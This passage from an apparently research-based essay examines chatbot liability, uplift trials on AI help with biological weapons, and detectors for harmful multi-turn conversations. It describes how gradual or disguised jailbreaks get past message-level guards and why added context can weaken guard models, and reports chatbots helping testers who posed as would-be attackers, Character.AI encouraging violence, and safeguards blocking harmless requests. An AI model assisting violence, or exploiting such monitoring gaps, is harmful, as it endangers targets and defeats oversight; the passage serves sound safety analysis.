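| Is a chatbot's output speech? | One trial judge declined to say so at an early stage | Volokh's view that it is protected; Salib's that it is not |
| Can a company rely on its users' right to receive speech? | The same judge said yes | Whether that right would defeat a claim |
| Is a chatbot a product? | The same judge let such a claim proceed | OpenAI's view that ChatGPT is not one |
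| Is the maker an accomplice when a chatbot helps a user commit a crime? | Apparently nothing yet | Florida's theory that OpenAI may be a principal |
| Is OpenAI liable for deceiving Floridians? | Only that a state court should hear the case | The state's claims and OpenAI's defences |

### Does looking create knowledge?

A company that monitors conversations may acquire the knowledge it lacked in Carl's case. Suppose a classifier flags his third message. Until a reviewer reads the message, nobody at the company knows what Carl wrote, and the classifier's score is only an estimate. Once she reads it, she knows roughly what Owen knew. If the company then let the chatbot keep answering Carl's technical questions, it would be in nearly the same position as Owen. The chatbot's answers from before she read the message would not count, just as Owen's earlier answer did not.

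Many flagged conversations are far less clear than Carl's. A reviewer who read Paul's five messages would have reason to worry about Laura but would not know that Paul was planning an attack. If only one in a thousand users who fit a pattern goes on to attack someone, a reviewer who sees a flag for that pattern is far from knowing that the user will.

The hardest case is a flag that nobody has read while the chatbot keeps answering. An ordinary backlog is not wilful blindness, because nobody is deliberately avoiding the truth. But a policy, adopted on legal advice, of leaving the most alarming flags unopened might count as wilful blindness, which courts could treat as knowledge. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the doctrine could apply when a company knows of specific behaviour connected with a crime. Under these rules, a company with no detector may face less legal risk than one that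 detects threats and responds badly, because it has no flags to ignore.

Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might avoid liability by not investigating what their models say or why, and that correcting a model could later serve as evidence that its maker knew of the danger. Congress passed Section 230 partly to fix a similar problem, since earlier law had exposed online services to more liability if they tried to remove harmful material. Henderson and colleagues would read the statute's protection for good-faith removal broadly, so that a company's efforts to correct its model's false statements did not increase its liability.

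Reading users' conversations also carries a legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who say OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations. If the allegation is true, people do read some of what users write to ChatGPT, but that would not show that anyone had read a particular conversation before the chatbot replied.

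Negligence law, by contrast, gives companies a reason to look for dangerous conversations. It judges them by what they should have known, so failing to look can itself be negligent. Henderson and colleagues note that investing in prevention may count as reasonable care. OpenAI faces many civil suits and apparently no criminal charges, so it probably has more to lose now by ignoring dangerous conversations than by finding them. That could change if courts accepted its argument that it had no duty to warn and also treated every flag as knowledge. Detection would then increase a company's legal risk and bring it little legal benefit.

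Henderson and colleagues propose dropping the state-of-mind test for false statements about people. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce the risk, and following best practices would give it a safe harbour. The same approach could work for help with crimes. A company that ran a reasonable detector and stopped helping users after a credible flag would be protected even if it had missed Carl. But a court or regulator would have to decide how high a miss rate is still reasonable. The industry is also so young that its standard practices are largely ones the companies chose themselves.

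## How much does a chatbot add to what a person could do alone?

A court applying accomplice law can ignore whether Paul could have found Laura's shift times without help, but a company deciding what its chatbot should answer probably can't. The usual measure of what a chatbot adds is uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with their other resources.

General information and operational collaboration probably differ in how much they add to what a person could do alone (uplift). A chatbot adds little by giving a fact that a search engine gives equally well. It may add more by fitting facts to a person's plan or working out why a step failed, since no website covers that particular plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly argues that the internet is full of contradictory information and that a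 website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest.

### How an uplift study works

In the simplest design, researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. Experts then grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The comparison group needs internet access because a real attacker would have it.

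Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio:

*U* = average score with the model ÷ average score without it.

A ratio of 1 between people's scores with and without the model means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled their score. If nobody can do the task without the model but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new ability. The highest possible ratio depends on how well people do unaided. If they score 10 out of 100, a model could raise their score tenfold, but if they score 80, the ratio can't exceed 1.25.

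Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people worked productively with the model or just copied its answer. They also distinguish uplift studies from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something dangerous. Red-teamers usually stop once they succeed, so they don't learn whether anybody could have used the answer or found it elsewhere.

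Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit crimes, so they rely on written plans or harmless practical tasks, and success at these may not predict success at an actual crime. Several studies also remove some or all of a model's safeguards to find out the most it could contribute. The word "uplift" can also mislead, because a model can make people do worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify the direction of the effect.

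### Trials of written plans

The early studies found little benefit from adding a chatbot. In a RAND Corporation study from January 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Vaccaro and colleagues give its ratio as 0.94, meaning the teams with a chatbot did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported mild gains in accuracy and completeness for people using GPT-4. That study had 100 participants, and its ratio of 1.15 was not significant either.

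Anthropic found a larger effect in a trial it published in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two outside firms, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
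|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors, so even the better plans would have failed. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but too close to it for the company to rule out the risk. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards.

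That caution seems right for such small groups. The ratio would be about 1.3 if the control group's true average were at the top of its range and the Opus 4 group's at the bottom, and above 6 at the opposite extremes. The upper threshold was also a poor fit for this trial, because with a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. However, Anthropic had an alternative threshold that did not use the ratio.

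The grading also affected the results. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's earlier report on a previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratio for that model was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that company evaluations of this kind are not strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mainly because the evaluations reveal so little. Epoch AI still considers Anthropic's precautions largely justified.

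A much larger trial at Amazon tested a model before its release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans involving one of four kinds of weapon of mass destruction. One group worked with the model and another without it. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, so that the trial could measure how much the model helped improve an existing plan as well as create a new one.

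Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people created plans and when they revised them. They found such an improvement for only one of the four kinds of weapon. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. For at least one kind of weapon, the results for creating and revising plans were in opposite directions. The revision results are weaker evidence because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the change may have come from having a second day.

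The researchers chose the target, the event and the means before the participants began, so the trial can't show how much a model helps people make those choices, which are a central part of operational collaboration.

### Trials of practical work and of questions on a computer

A good written plan may still fail if the person can't do the practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks in a real laboratory without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Assessors did not know which group the work came from.

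The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

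Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

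Other laboratory trials have been very small. Anthropic found no uplift in a 2024 pilot with eight people, all of whom did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies this small can't rely on the usual significance tests and must also use observations of what participants did.

AI made a much bigger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had a science background, could program, and typically did one task each, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95%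 confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts could not use AI and had at most 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so many people did not get the best answers from them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests based on these results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The computer tasks also had known correct answers, whereas the laboratory novices had to find out for themselves whether the advice worked.

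### Which kind of help mattered?

Hong and colleagues found in chat transcripts that participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but struggled on a task that required the model to recommend specific materials, because it often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to request the right ones. These models therefore seem to have been better at explaining general procedures than at tailoring their help to a specific task, which suggests that tailored help does not always add more. Newer models may be better at tailoring.

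Hong and colleagues checked on one task whether more use of AI predicted success, and it did not. Both the AI group and the internet group named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The Amazon trial suggests that the quality of a model's instructions is also a poor guide to uplift. Experts judged the instructions to be at expert level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the kind of weapon, yet three of the four kinds showed no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues also used a crude keyword test, which found technical instructions in at least 96% of conversations for every kind of weapon. A detector that looked only for instructions therefore could not have distinguished the kind with material uplift from the other three.

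No published trial seems to have compared the effects of replies that give general information with those of replies that give help fitted to a plan. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 behaviours in what participants wrote, including how much they deferred to the models, but these describe the users more than the help they received.

### Anthropic's 2026 trials and risk judgements

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise wrote instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each set of instructions contained. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 failures. Ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and six who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete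 set of instructions. In five runs without a human, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0, so the biologists do not seem to have added much.

Anthropic also asked ten such biologists to plan a catastrophe with Mythos Preview. It called this an uplift trial but described no comparison group, so the uplift was judged by experts. The graders did not consider any plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. In some cases, the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. Such help is operational collaboration because it is tailored to a plan, but it may leave the user no closer to succeeding, or even further away.

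Anthropic uses these results to judge its models against two thresholds. The lower one is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one is whether it could help expert-backed teams with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For Mythos Preview, the company applied safeguards aimed at the lower threshold and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026.

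Anthropic released that model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). The general-use version, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. When Anthropic announced the earlier Fable 5, it wrote that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift" and admitted that its safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests. The company therefore restricts help that no trial has shown to be enough for success. The possible death toll makes this reasonable for biological weapons, but it is a weaker reason to refuse questions about when a building is busy.

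### Harm scores in HarmAmp

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so many researchers test the chatbot without human participants. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) introduced HarmAmp, a benchmark of harmful aims in 12 categories. They expanded each aim into a plan of about four steps. A language model then played a malicious user pursuing the plan over a conversation. The harm score is the percentage of conversations in which a guard model flagged the chatbot's output as harmful.

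Guo and colleagues compared these conversations with single requests that stated the whole aim. They used 132 harmful aims and three fairly small models.

| Model | Harm score, one request | Harm score, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

Testing only single requests would have made all three models seem much safer than they were. GPT-5-mini, for example, produced nothing harmful in response to the single requests but gave harmful responses in 19 of the 132 conversations. Some of the increase may be because a conversation gives a model several chances to produce something harmful.

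Dividing the conversation score by the single-request score gives about 9 for Llama, 56 for Qwen and infinity for GPT-5-mini. These ratios compare two ways of asking a chatbot, so they don't measure uplift, which compares people who have a chatbot with people who don't. No human took part in HarmAmp, so nobody had to understand or use the replies, and a reply can count as harmful even if it is wrong. Guo and colleagues tried to keep only aims that needed more help than a web search could give. But a language model judged which aims qualified and the researchers checked its judgements, so they assumed the advantage over web search that an uplift study would measure.

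HarmAmp is still closer to Paul's conversation than the biology trials are. In 23% of its scenarios, the main danger is that the chatbot turns information the user supplies into something he can use to act against a target.

### Do chatbots help after a user has shown intent?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the news network CNN tested whether chatbots help users who have already hinted at violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how testers posing as 13-year-old boys tried ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. According to passages of the report reproduced in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, the testers presented themselves as planning violence before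 they asked about locations and weapons.

LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped supposed attackers in more than half of their responses. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and Engadget reports that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

These results measure whether chatbots comply with requests. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) mentions office addresses among the information chatbots supplied, and a search engine would often find those just as easily. A chatbot could therefore fail this test badly while adding almost nothing to what a user could do alone.

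The test does show that lack of context doesn't explain every failure. Paul showed his hostility only in his last message, but CCDH's testers showed theirs before they asked for help, and most of the chatbots often helped anyway. Companies have updated many of these chatbots since 2025, so the percentages may be out of date.

### Violence against a particular person or place

There seems to be no public uplift trial for violence against a particular person or place. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how language models affect people's performance on harmful tasks. Eight concern weapons of mass destruction, nearly all of them biological, and one concerns cybersecurity. None of the later trials covers violence against a particular person or place either.

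The existing results on biological work can't simply be applied to other kinds of attack. Biological work is difficult, so unaided novices score low and a model has plenty of room to improve their results. Someone planning to attack a person they know may need very little information. If 90% of volunteers could use a search engine to find out when a student union is busiest, the uplift ratio could not exceed 1.11 (100% divided by 90%), however good the chatbot was. The ratio also would not include any time the chatbot saved, so researchers would need to measure that separately.

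Researchers could run a harmless version of such a trial by asking volunteers to find out when a consenting colleague finishes work. One group would use only a search engine, and the other would use a search engine and a chatbot. Comparing the groups' accuracy and time would help show whether answering a question like Paul's adds anything to what he could find himself.

An uplift trial would not show whether a chatbot makes someone more willing to attack, because its volunteers pursue a harmful goal that the researchers gave them. A user may get approval rather than facts from a chatbot, as the Pittsburgh stalker seems to have done. A chatbot could have an uplift ratio of 1 on every question such a user asks and still make him more dangerous.

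## Does reading the whole conversation work better than reading each message?

Each of Paul's questions about Laura could look ordinary on its own, so reading the whole conversation should help a detector. Published tests suggest that it can, but mainly when developers designed or trained the detector for conversations. Giving a whole conversation to a detector built for single messages often makes it less accurate.

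### The any-message rule

The simplest way to apply message-level detection to a conversation is to flag the conversation if the detector flags any message in it. False positives then accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag this share of harmless conversations with *n* messages:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, a detector would flag about 4.9% of harmless conversations with 50 messages. At 1% per message, it would flag 39.5% of them. To flag only 0.1% of these conversations, it would need a rate of about 0.002% per message, which would make it miss more harmful messages.

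Real errors are not independent. A nurse who asks about drug doses may trigger the same error repeatedly, while most users never trigger it. The detector would then flag fewer than 4.9% of conversations, but its errors would fall mostly on the same kinds of harmless users.

The any-message rule also misses harm that no single message shows. If all five of Paul's messages look ordinary, the detector has a 0.5% chance of flagging him, the same as for any harmless user who sends five messages. Gradual requests can therefore get past message-level checks, whether or not the user intends that.

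Averaging the message scores doesn't solve this, because an average can never exceed the highest score. Twenty messages that each score 0.4 have an average of 0.4, the same as one such message. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves that weighted averages have this limit and proposes instead adding together the highest score, a measure of how persistently risk appears, and a measure of how many kinds of risk appear. This method caught 90.8% of 588 harmful conversations and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless ones. The harmful conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts and the harmless ones from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so some of the method's success may reflect differences between the two sources.

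Developers can also prevent false positives from accumulating by setting the threshold for whole conversations. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) starts with a sample of harmful conversations and chooses the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them in time. With 99 sample conversations and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop 95 of them. If new harmful conversations come from the same mix as the sample, the system will stop at least 95% of them on average. The guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations are stopped, so a detector that stopped every conversation would satisfy it.

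### One detector, two methods

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them harmful. The paper's system, BAGEL, contains nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single prompts. It picks some of the nine at random and averages their scores. The researchers first applied the any-message rule, then joined all the turns of each conversation into one text and scored that. They also tested other companies' detectors, including OpenAI's moderation tool.

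| Detector | What it scored | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, one classifier | Each message | 11.7% | 86.2% |
| BAGEL, one classifier | Whole conversation | 23.2% | 59.3% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | Each message | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | Whole conversation | 15.5% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Each message | 70.9% | 23.9% |
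| OpenAI's moderation tool | Whole conversation | 88.6% | 6.2% |

With one classifier, flagging a conversation if any single message was flagged missed half as many harmful conversations as scoring the whole conversation at once. But neither method is usable, because out of a million harmless conversations, the any-message rule would flag 862,000 and the whole-conversation method would flag 593,000.

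The any-message rule's low miss rate is also misleading, because BAGEL flagged 86.2% of conversations under that rule. Flagging that many at random would miss 13.8% of the harmful ones, only slightly more than the 11.7% BAGEL missed. Reading the whole conversation improved on chance by more. BAGEL then flagged 59.3% of conversations and missed 23.2% of the harmful ones, while flagging the same share at random would miss 40.7%.

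Reading the whole conversation was better on both measures with all nine classifiers, though it still flagged half of the harmless conversations. With OpenAI's tool, it reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

The comparison probably understates how well reading the whole conversation can work. BAGEL's classifiers accept at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so Hassan and colleagues had to cut longer conversations to a few hundred words. They also didn't train any of the classifiers on conversations.

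### Why more context can make a detector worse

Zhang and colleagues tested the guard model Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns of each conversation. They used six sets of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content its developer wants it to refuse. For each set, they adjusted the threshold so that the guard model stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The guard model let more jailbreaks succeed on five of the six sets when it had the earlier turns. On one set of jailbreaks written by an AI model, the success rate rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. The earlier turns made little difference on the two sets based on jailbreaks by human testers.

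One likely reason is that a small amount of harmful text is harder to detect among a lot of harmless text. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guard models and found that the share of unsafe content they caught fell by over 50% on average as the surrounding text grew. With ordinary conversation as the surrounding text, the share caught by six guard models fell from 68.7% at about 250 tokens to 27.3% at 32,000. *LongGuard* attributes the drop to the shrinking proportion of unsafe text rather than to length itself.

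Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a similar effect with a different kind of detector. It calculates how a model's internal settings would have to change to make the model more likely to agree to a request, then compares that change with the one that known unsafe requests produce. The researchers applied it to 537 jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 WildChat conversations, using only the users' messages. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was 0.81 when the detector scored each message separately, 0.76 with three messages at a time, and 0.74 with all of a user's messages together.

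The ranking reversed when Sheta and colleagues repeated the test on another model, although every version performed only slightly better than guessing. Dilution therefore doesn't always occur, and developers need to test how much context helps their own detector.

A detector trained on single prompts may also rely on the wrong pattern. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that models' internal representations of harmfulness shifted during a conversation and often didn't match those from single prompts. They also became easier to separate from harmless ones as the conversation continued, which a detector trained on conversations could probably use.

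### Comparing turns with each other

Hu and colleagues trained a detector specifically for conversations. They wanted to avoid joining all the turns into one text because a transformer, the standard design for language models, compares every token with every other. Joining twenty-four turns of 256 tokens gives 6,144 tokens, which require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the turns separately requires about 1.6 million.

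Their detector therefore works at two levels:

1. The lower level processes each turn separately. It produces a summary of the turn, in the form of 768 numbers, and a similar list of numbers for every token.
2. The upper level compares the summaries with each other, using labels that show the order of the turns and who wrote them. It can also look back at individual tokens in any turn.
3. The detector combines the results into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

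In Paul's conversation, the upper level could connect Laura's name in his second message with the question about a shift in his fourth. Its training determines whether it would classify that connection as suspicious.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It flagged 92.1% of the jailbreaks (its recall) and 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Of the conversations it flagged, 95.9% were jailbreaks (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.9394 out of 1.

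The best competitor was Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. It missed 21.7% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations, while the specialised detector missed 7.9% of the jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.8691 for Claude, but the precision and recall they report give an F1 of about 0.84, so their detector's lead may be larger than they say.

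The test favoured the specialised detector, which was trained on nearly 100,000 labelled conversations containing many of the types of jailbreak used in the test. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that repeated text from the training set, but the detector may still find it easy to recognise a new conversation that uses a familiar type of jailbreak. Anthropic has also released stronger models since the test.

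The researchers then removed parts of the upper level to see what each contributed.

| Version of the upper level | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries but can't look back at tokens | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at tokens but can't compare summaries | 21.7% | 3.0% |
| Only averages the summaries | 24.4% | 4.6% |

Most of the improvement in catching jailbreaks comes from comparing the turns with each other. Looking back at particular words nearly halves the false positives. This may be because many harmless conversations also become steadily more detailed, and only their wording shows that they are harmless.

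All four versions use the whole conversation, so this experiment shows how much the method of combining turns matters. Hu and colleagues did not test the any-message rule, so the results can't show how much better the detector is than that rule.

### Judging a reply by what the user asked

A reply can also be hard to judge without the question. "Half past seven" is harmless in most conversations, but not if the user has said he wants to hurt a nurse and asked when she leaves work. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's reply, and the second was not given the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that it classified some harmful replies as harmless for that reason.

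They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through.

Anthropic asked outside testers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, though with only two weaknesses found, some of the drop may be due to chance. The exchange classifier also refused 0.038% of queries from real users, compared with 0.073% for the earlier system. Context therefore seems to have made the system harder to defeat and less likely to refuse real users.

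The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a light check runs on every exchange and a heavier one runs only on those the first check flags. The first check in the final system is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chatbot already produces while writing. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the heavier classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

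The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries in that trial and cost 3.5% as much to run as the earlier system. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

The probe has to score a reply while it is still being written, but each training label describes a complete exchange. This mismatch is a problem for any detector that must judge an unfinished conversation. If two exchanges begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to give their harmless opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe could then give the opening a low score without a penalty and still learn from what followed. The researchers also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would be less likely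 to trigger a flag.

The 0.05% refusal rate is per query, so the chance of a refusal grows with each query, as it does under the any-message rule. If errors were independent, about 2.5% of 50-query conversations would include a refusal. The tests also covered only weapons of mass destruction, where replies often contain recognisable technical content. They don't show whether an exchange classifier would detect the danger in a nurse's working hours.

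### Combining separate judgements

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, kept message-level detection and added two other judgements. A language model scores the current message, *r*, from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent and whether the chatbot's last reply may have helped. The system converts these two judgements into a number, *h*, and calculates

total = *r* + (1 − (*r* − 1)/4) × *h*

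The history counts in full when the current message looks harmless (*r* = 1) and not at all when the message is as alarming as possible (*r* = 5). This suits conversations in which someone states a harmful aim and then asks an ordinary question. The system adds a penalty if the total keeps rising from turn to turn, and refuses once the total is high enough.

*THRD* includes one of the clearest comparisons between the two approaches. An automated jailbreak method succeeded in 86.7% of attempts against an unprotected Llama 3 model. The rate fell to 33.3% when the paper's defense checked only the current message, and to 1.6% when it also checked the history and the replies. Most jailbreaks looked harmless at the first turn, and the defense first caught more than 70% of them at the second turn or later. In another test, shuffling the earlier messages had little effect, so their content seems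 to have mattered more than their order.

THRD takes 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, which is too slow for most chatbots. Ma and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals only on single prompts, where THRD raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points, so its false positive rate on long harmless conversations could be quite different.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes STREAM, a small language model that reads the dialogue and adds a warning to the user's message if it detects harmful intent. The chatbot then decides how to respond. STREAM was trained on 2,177 dialogues in which people had labelled the intent and severity of each turn. It lowered the average success rate of three jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%. Training mattered much more than access to the conversation. The same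 small model without this training and Llama Guard 3 both read the dialogues too, but they lowered the rate only to 79.3% and 77.3% respectively.

One jailbreak method still succeeded in 90% of attempts against STREAM. Kuo and colleagues also told annotators what each attacker wanted before they labelled the dialogues, so the labels have the same hindsight problem as the Florida logs.

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) looked at the path of a conversation instead of its content. They turned each message into a point in a mathematical space where similar messages lie close together, then measured the shape of the line joining the points. They used these measurements to score 7,525 automated jailbreak attempts and try to separate the successful ones from the failures. A successful attempt had a 0.99 probability of scoring higher than a failed one.

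Almost all of that came from the length of the conversations. Failed attempts continued to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the probability fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, so the path seems to contain a weak early signal. But every conversation in the study was a jailbreak attempt, so the results don't show whether the method could tell Paul from Ruth.

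### What the test conversations contain

Zhang and colleagues found no existing dataset that met their needs, including harmful conversations with a label on every turn and a set of harmless conversations. They made their own by having one AI model attack another. Most of the other test conversations are also staged. In the test set that Hu and colleagues used, about 55% of the jailbreaks were generated for the purpose, and much of the rest came from researchers' earlier collections. Many staged conversations are about technical subjects, such as hacking or chemical weapons.

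People who stage a jailbreak know the chatbot should refuse, so they disguise what they want or keep trying after a refusal. About half of the jailbreaks in Hu and colleagues' training set present a harmful request as something legitimate, such as research or fiction. Phoenix Ikner does not seem to have disguised his requests before the Florida shooting. He asked plain questions, and ChatGPT answered them. Paul has no reason to disguise his questions either. A detector that has learned to recognise disguise and persistence could therefore do very well on these tests and miss both Ikner and Paul.

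None of these studies describes a set of sincere users whose plans gradually became specific. WildChat may contain a few, since its conversations are real, but researchers mostly use it as a source of harmless examples. If someone like Ikner were in it, flagging him could be counted as a false positive. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak attempts in their WildChat sample and kept them among the harmless conversations because real traffic contains such material.

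The choice of harmless conversations can greatly change a detector's false positive rate. Sheta and colleagues first set a threshold using polite AI-written conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, and their detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of them. With the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one research dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample that users had shared online. A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work for a company unless the harmless conversations in the test resemble those the company receives.

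Datasets also differ in what they count as a harmful conversation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some label any attempt as a jailbreak, while others require the chatbot to have produced harmful content. If a user says he wants to kill someone and asks for help, and the chatbot refuses, the conversation is harmful under the first definition and safe under the second. An F1 score that mixes the two kinds of label is hard to interpret. Counting only successes makes sense for a company that wants to block harmful replies, but one deciding whether to call the police also needs to count attempts, because a refusal does not make the user any less dangerous.

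## Can a detector find the turn at which help becomes harmful?

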